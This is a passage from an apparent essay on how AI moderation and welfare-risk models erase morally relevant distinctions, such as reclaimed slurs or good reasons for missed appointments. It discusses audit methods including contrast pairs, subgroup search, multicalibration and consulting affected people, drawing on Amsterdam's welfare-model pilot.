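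Moderation tools already in use can fail much more severely. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's automatic filter, using private channels. Even at its strictest setting, the filter caught only 22% of hateful comments. It missed up to 94% on some datasets, but removed all of the missed comments once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. The filter thus gave too much weight to particular words relative to what the speaker was doing with them.

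Such errors can also affect what later models learn. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes only examples judged harmless, but a classifier used to filter training text for language models rated 7.8% of them as toxic. A second hate-speech classifier rated 31.2% as toxic. If developers remove such text before training, the model has fewer chances to learn the slang's friendly meaning.

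### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a study from November, tested whether four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models can recognize this. It used 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, which members of the affected communities had labeled as reclaimed or derogatory. Most of these eight systems date from 2024 or earlier.

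They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three words, and nearly all scored below zero on the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system could reach about 59% accuracy by calling every post reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system exceeded that accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions.

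WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, so its output was almost completely invariant to the difference between them. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and this result doesn't show that it fails at that. But platforms increasingly reuse such systems for other purposes.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some systems and made two general-purpose models worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, but largely by becoming more lenient. After the researchers added an instruction that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which made it more likely to miss real abuse. Much of the gain from prompts for difference awareness likewise came from making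 models more likely to give one answer.

### A speaker the model cannot see

The meaning of a slur may depend on who writes it, and the text often doesn't show who that is. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) produced the 300 labeled posts for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They asked community members whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

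The researchers compared the share who said yes with the score from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool that is now being retired. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 if not, so the tool's scores fitted an outsider's use of the word much better than a Black speaker's. Chance and colleagues connect this difference to Black users' reports that platforms suppress their posts and that users censor themselves to avoid suppression.

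Perspective API received only the text, not the speaker's identity, so no training on the text alone could make it score the same words differently for different speakers.

The community members also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 counts as high, their agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question about the three words. On whether the n-word was reclaimed, it was slightly below zero. Chance and Chang used majority votes from these judgments as the correct answers, so the models' poor results on the n-word may partly reflect unreliable labels. This weakens the evidence that the models classify Black speakers' language less accurately than other groups', though it doesn't excuse a system that flags every post.

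One possible repair is to infer the speaker's identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether the author of an Italian or Spanish post belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, and used what it had learned to help detect reclaimed slurs. Their method performed statistically no better than a strong standard classifier. A platform that adopted it would also be guessing its users' sexual orientation, and people whose writing didn't fit the patterns the model had learned would not benefit.

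Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on who wrote them to human reviewers. The reviewers would need context such as the author's profile and the surrounding conversation, because even members of the affected communities could not agree when they had only the text.

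## Finding lost distinctions and choosing which to keep

Auditors usually check a model for the differences they thought to list. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's bias analysis of its welfare model did not include whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports checked and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children. The gap grew when the city reweighted its data to treat nationalities more equally. The journalists could discover this because the city had data on parenthood. A distinction that a representation has lost is harder to discover when nobody has listed it and no column in the data records it.

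### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two cases that differ in one respect and should be treated differently. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples from ten language datasets that usually changed the correct answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the original tests.

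Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, which credits a model only if it gets every version of an example right. This exposes models that treat the versions alike. Suppose an engineer writes 100 pairs of benefit cases, and in each pair only one claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. A model that recommends sanctions for everyone gets half of the 200 cases right but none of the 100 pairs.

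To test the benefits office's model, the engineer could write two files that each show three missed appointments, explained by hospital stays in one and unexplained in the other. If the form has no field for reasons, the two files are identical and the problem lies in the form. If the files differ but their codes are the same, the encoder has merged the two claimants. If the codes differ but the recommendations don't, the reason may be hard to extract from the code or unused, and the engineer can try a probe or a new readout. Codes in a large network rarely match exactly, so the engineer should also measure, for comparison, how far a code moves after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a new reference number.

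Even if both the codes and the recommendations differ, the model may be responding to something other than the reason. Liga, Yu and Magnini demonstrated this problem in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). They wrote pairs of phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. For comparison, they wrote similar pairs that differed in manners, prudence, taste or quality of evidence, and pairs that described things instead of conduct. Five people who didn't know the categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

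The researchers then studied attention heads that changed the moral answers of 14 language models. These heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms when the prompt contained the word "morally", and for a share about 10% smaller when it didn't, so they were not specific to morality. Most of the supposedly moral features found with sparse autoencoders mainly detected the word "morally". The researchers would have missed both results if they had tested only moral pairs. The models could usually identify whether a phrase was a matter of morality, manners or another standard, so they did represent the distinction in some form.

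The benefits office needs similar controls. In a second pair of files, both could mention a hospital, one because of an operation and the other because of a charity concert. A model that separates the first pair but not the second may be detecting only the word "hospital".

Contrast pairs are quick to write, since Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can produce 1,000 good examples in about a week. But they warn that the method has "only negative predictive power". A model that fails a pair handles those cases wrongly, but one that passes may still get similar cases wrong, because nobody can write a pair for every case. The method also can't test a difference nobody has thought of.

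### Searching for subgroups

Subgroup search looks for groups that nobody has labeled. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced a version for hidden stratification. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, take the features from its last internal layer, and use them to group similar cases within each label. They then measure the classifier's errors in each group and train a new model to do better on the group where the classifier did worst.

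They tried this on photographs of skin lesions labeled benign or malignant. The ordinary model had an overall AUC of 0.957, but nearly half of the benign images contained a colored patch that made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the search also divided the benign images without patches into groups that the labels didn't specify. At least 77% of the lesions in one group had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. The AUC fell to 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy, so the model did worst on lesions that doctors also found difficult. Retraining did not improve that AUC, although on the Waterbirds photographs it raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 63% to 76%.

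The groups can be hard to interpret. In a set of celebrity faces, the ordinary model recognized blond hair in only 40% of blond men, and the closest matching group contained 88% of the blond men in the training data. But blond men made up only 14% of that group, so a person looking through it might not have noticed the problem. When the researchers grouped the faces by the features of another, more broadly trained network, the figure rose to 93%. A different network can therefore reveal groups that the model under test separates poorly. *Beyond Metadata* notes that groups found in medical images may also mean little to doctors.

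Some groups will have high error rates by chance. If a model errs on 10% of cases and an auditor examines 1,000 random groups of 50, about 25 of the groups will have an error rate of 20% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the groups found by such a search as unconfirmed candidates. An auditor should test them again on new cases.

A more basic limitation is that the search looks for differences in accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish two subgroups whose features have the same distribution, but point out that the model must then perform equally well on both. Equal performance is reassuring only if the label captures everything that matters. The two claimants with three absences each have a 40% chance of missing the next appointment, so a forecast of 40% is equally accurate for both and the search finds no difference between them,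 even though it would be unfair to sanction both.

An auditor could instead compare the office's model with a richer encoder and list the cases that only the richer one separates. Losing most of these distinctions would be harmless, so someone would still have to judge which ones matter. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering concepts nobody has named, including ones that bias a model's outputs. But they can only break down information that is in the activations, so they can't reveal what an encoder has erased.

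### Multicalibration

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected that reducing the model's bias against migrants might still leave migrant women worse off. Correcting that might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, and so on. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard called multicalibration that covers many overlapping groups at once.

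Let C be a collection of groups that a certain class of tests can pick out, such as all combinations of up to four attributes. For a group S in C, let S_v be the members of S who receive the score v. The scores are multicalibrated, within a tolerance α, if

|v − E[p*ᵢ | i ∈ S_v]| ≤ α for every group S in C and every score v

Here p*ᵢ is the true probability of the outcome for person i, given the available data. The formal definition makes exceptions for very small sets of people.

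Suppose the benefits office gives every disabled claimant a score of 30%, their average rate of missed appointments. Half of them depend on an unreliable bus and miss 50% of their appointments, while the other half miss 10%. The score is calibrated for disabled claimants as a whole. But if C includes disabled claimants who depend on the bus, their error is |30% − 50%| = 20 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm searches for a group whose error exceeds the tolerance, corrects its scores and repeats the search until no such group remains. Here it would move the scores of the two halves toward 50% and 10%.

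The office can choose a class of tests without naming each group. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, for example, combinations of up to four define 87,440 groups. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although computing time can grow in proportion to the number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that multicalibration need not make predictions noticeably less accurate.

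In practice, people often still list the groups by hand. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, giving about 14 to 28 groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) blames the limited use of multicalibration in industry partly on the difficulty of specifying groups by hand, and proposes an algorithm that works on a larger scale.

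Multicalibration also protects only distinctions that affect the predicted outcome. Suppose the office records reasons for absences, and C includes two groups of claimants with three absences, those with a good reason and those with no reason. Both groups score 40% and miss 40% of their next appointments, so the error is zero in each and the scores pass the test.

A larger class of tests would not help, because even the true probabilities can hide the distinction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that these probabilities, p*, are multicalibrated for every possible collection of groups. But a score equal to p* gives the same value to everyone with the same chance of missing an appointment, whatever their reasons. A model can therefore satisfy the strictest version of multicalibration and still lose the distinction that matters for sanctions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that their method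 doesn't correct unfair data and offers little protection when the data contain too few attributes to identify the people who need it.

### Asking the people affected

All three methods can miss a distinction if the people using them haven't thought of it and it doesn't affect the recorded outcome. The people a model is used to judge may know of such distinctions from experience.

The 18 participants in the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues spent an average of 95 minutes writing their own fairness criteria. They first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard measures and gave them software for adapting these measures or building new ones. The model they assessed had learned from about 800 German credit records with 20 features. Each participant also set a limit on how much unfairness to tolerate, usually between 0% and 20%.

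| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A standard measure of outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of standard measures | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about which features the model may use, and how much | 18 | 12 |

Participants often wanted to protect people whom a standard audit would miss. Only 2 of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure concerned a legally protected attribute. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to be as likely to get a good rating as other workers with good credit. Another compared foreign workers with other workers, looking only at people with bad credit and short loans. Some wanted to protect people with more than two dependents.

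These results show that people without technical training can name distinctions precisely enough to test. But participants developed their ideas by studying the features already in the model, so the exercise was less suited to finding information the records left out. Many of their rules also required the model to ignore more information. The researchers recruited the participants through a university, and the people most exposed to unfair lending may have different concerns.

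Asking the general public is a poor substitute for asking the people affected. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Two of the three studies asked whether people would accept an AI system that decided benefit claims faster than officials but wrongly rejected more of them. On a 100-point scale, claimants were about 6 points less willing than others to let the AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US study and by 4.2 in the British one, even though the British study paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant made no clear difference. The gaps are small, but an office that consulted only the general public would overestimate how acceptable its system was to claimants.

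### What it costs to keep more

No useful representation can keep every difference, and keeping more threatens privacy. Twenty independent yes-or-no details, each true of half the population, have more than a million possible combinations, enough to single out many residents of a city of a million. A reason for missing an appointment may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a violent partner, and an official could use that information against the claimant. Extra detail also takes up room in the representation that the model might need for something else.

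The benefits office could keep all the original files for review. It could then train a new encoder whenever someone pointed out a missing distinction, and a reviewer could see details that the score leaves out. But the office would have to protect a large store of sensitive records, and the files would still lack any reason that nobody wrote down. Reviewers may also make little use of what they see, as the doctors did in the study of the hospital algorithm.

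Another option is to label the distinctions that people have named and train the encoder to keep them. Labeling a small share of cases may be enough, since a few reward labels recovered the lost feature in Pendharkar's experiment. The office would no longer need the full files for every decision, but this method protects only the labeled distinctions.

Collecting such labels may also be legally difficult. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 extended the EU AI Act's legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. Providers of high-risk systems must still meet strict conditions, according to the law firm DLA Piper. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. Those safeguards matter because records that could reveal an unfair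 invariance could also expose the people it harms.

The office could also leave some decisions to people who can consider new reasons. A claimant might explain that a violent former partner waits outside the building, a situation that no form covers and no engineer expected. A caseworker can recognize this as a good reason without anyone retraining the model. If Dancy is right that nobody can complete the list of exceptions to a moral principle, some decisions will always need this kind of judgment.

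Hearings take time, however. If claimants miss 10,000 appointments a month, a 20-minute conversation about each absence would take more than 3,300 hours. If only 600 of those absences could lead to a sanction, talking to those claimants would take 200 hours. The office could therefore send reminders automatically and hold a conversation before any sanction. The conversation should come first because a later appeal may not help someone who has already missed a rent payment.

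Caseworkers have biases too. When Amsterdam tested its existing procedure, it found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Hearing a claimant's reasons makes a fair decision possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### Who should decide

Engineers often choose which differences a model should ignore, and even a technical choice between fairness measures can depend on values. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, which suggests the opposite. A data scientist can't determine from the data which measure matters more. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

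Wu and colleagues give this choice to policy-makers rather than the public. They require policy-makers to explain openly how they handled conflicts, such as those between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, so people can criticize the choice.

The law is a more legitimate basis than an engineer's judgment for choosing which distinctions to keep, because it applies to everyone and elected representatives can change it. British law requires a benefits office to consider whether a claimant had a good reason, so an engineer has no authority to drop that distinction. But the law doesn't list every good reason, and affected people may think the law is unfair. A spokesperson for Amsterdam said the national welfare system "creates distrust" and obliges cities to punish people.

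Amsterdam also consulted a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients, other citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that finding a small percentage of irregularities did not justify processing so much personal data. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the pilot. The project's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, complained that the city had informed its politicians about the system instead of asking them to vote on it.

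The people affected have the best claim to say which differences matter to them, since they know things about their lives that no file records. They have a weaker claim to the final decision, because they disagree with each other, as the 47 criteria from 18 people suggest, and because the rules for benefits also affect taxpayers and future claimants. Elected officials can settle these conflicts and answer for the result, but only if the designers tell them which distinctions the model can't make. Consultation also gives the people affected little power if it can change a model's features but not whether the city uses the model.

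In Amsterdam, the elected official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Applications went back to the caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
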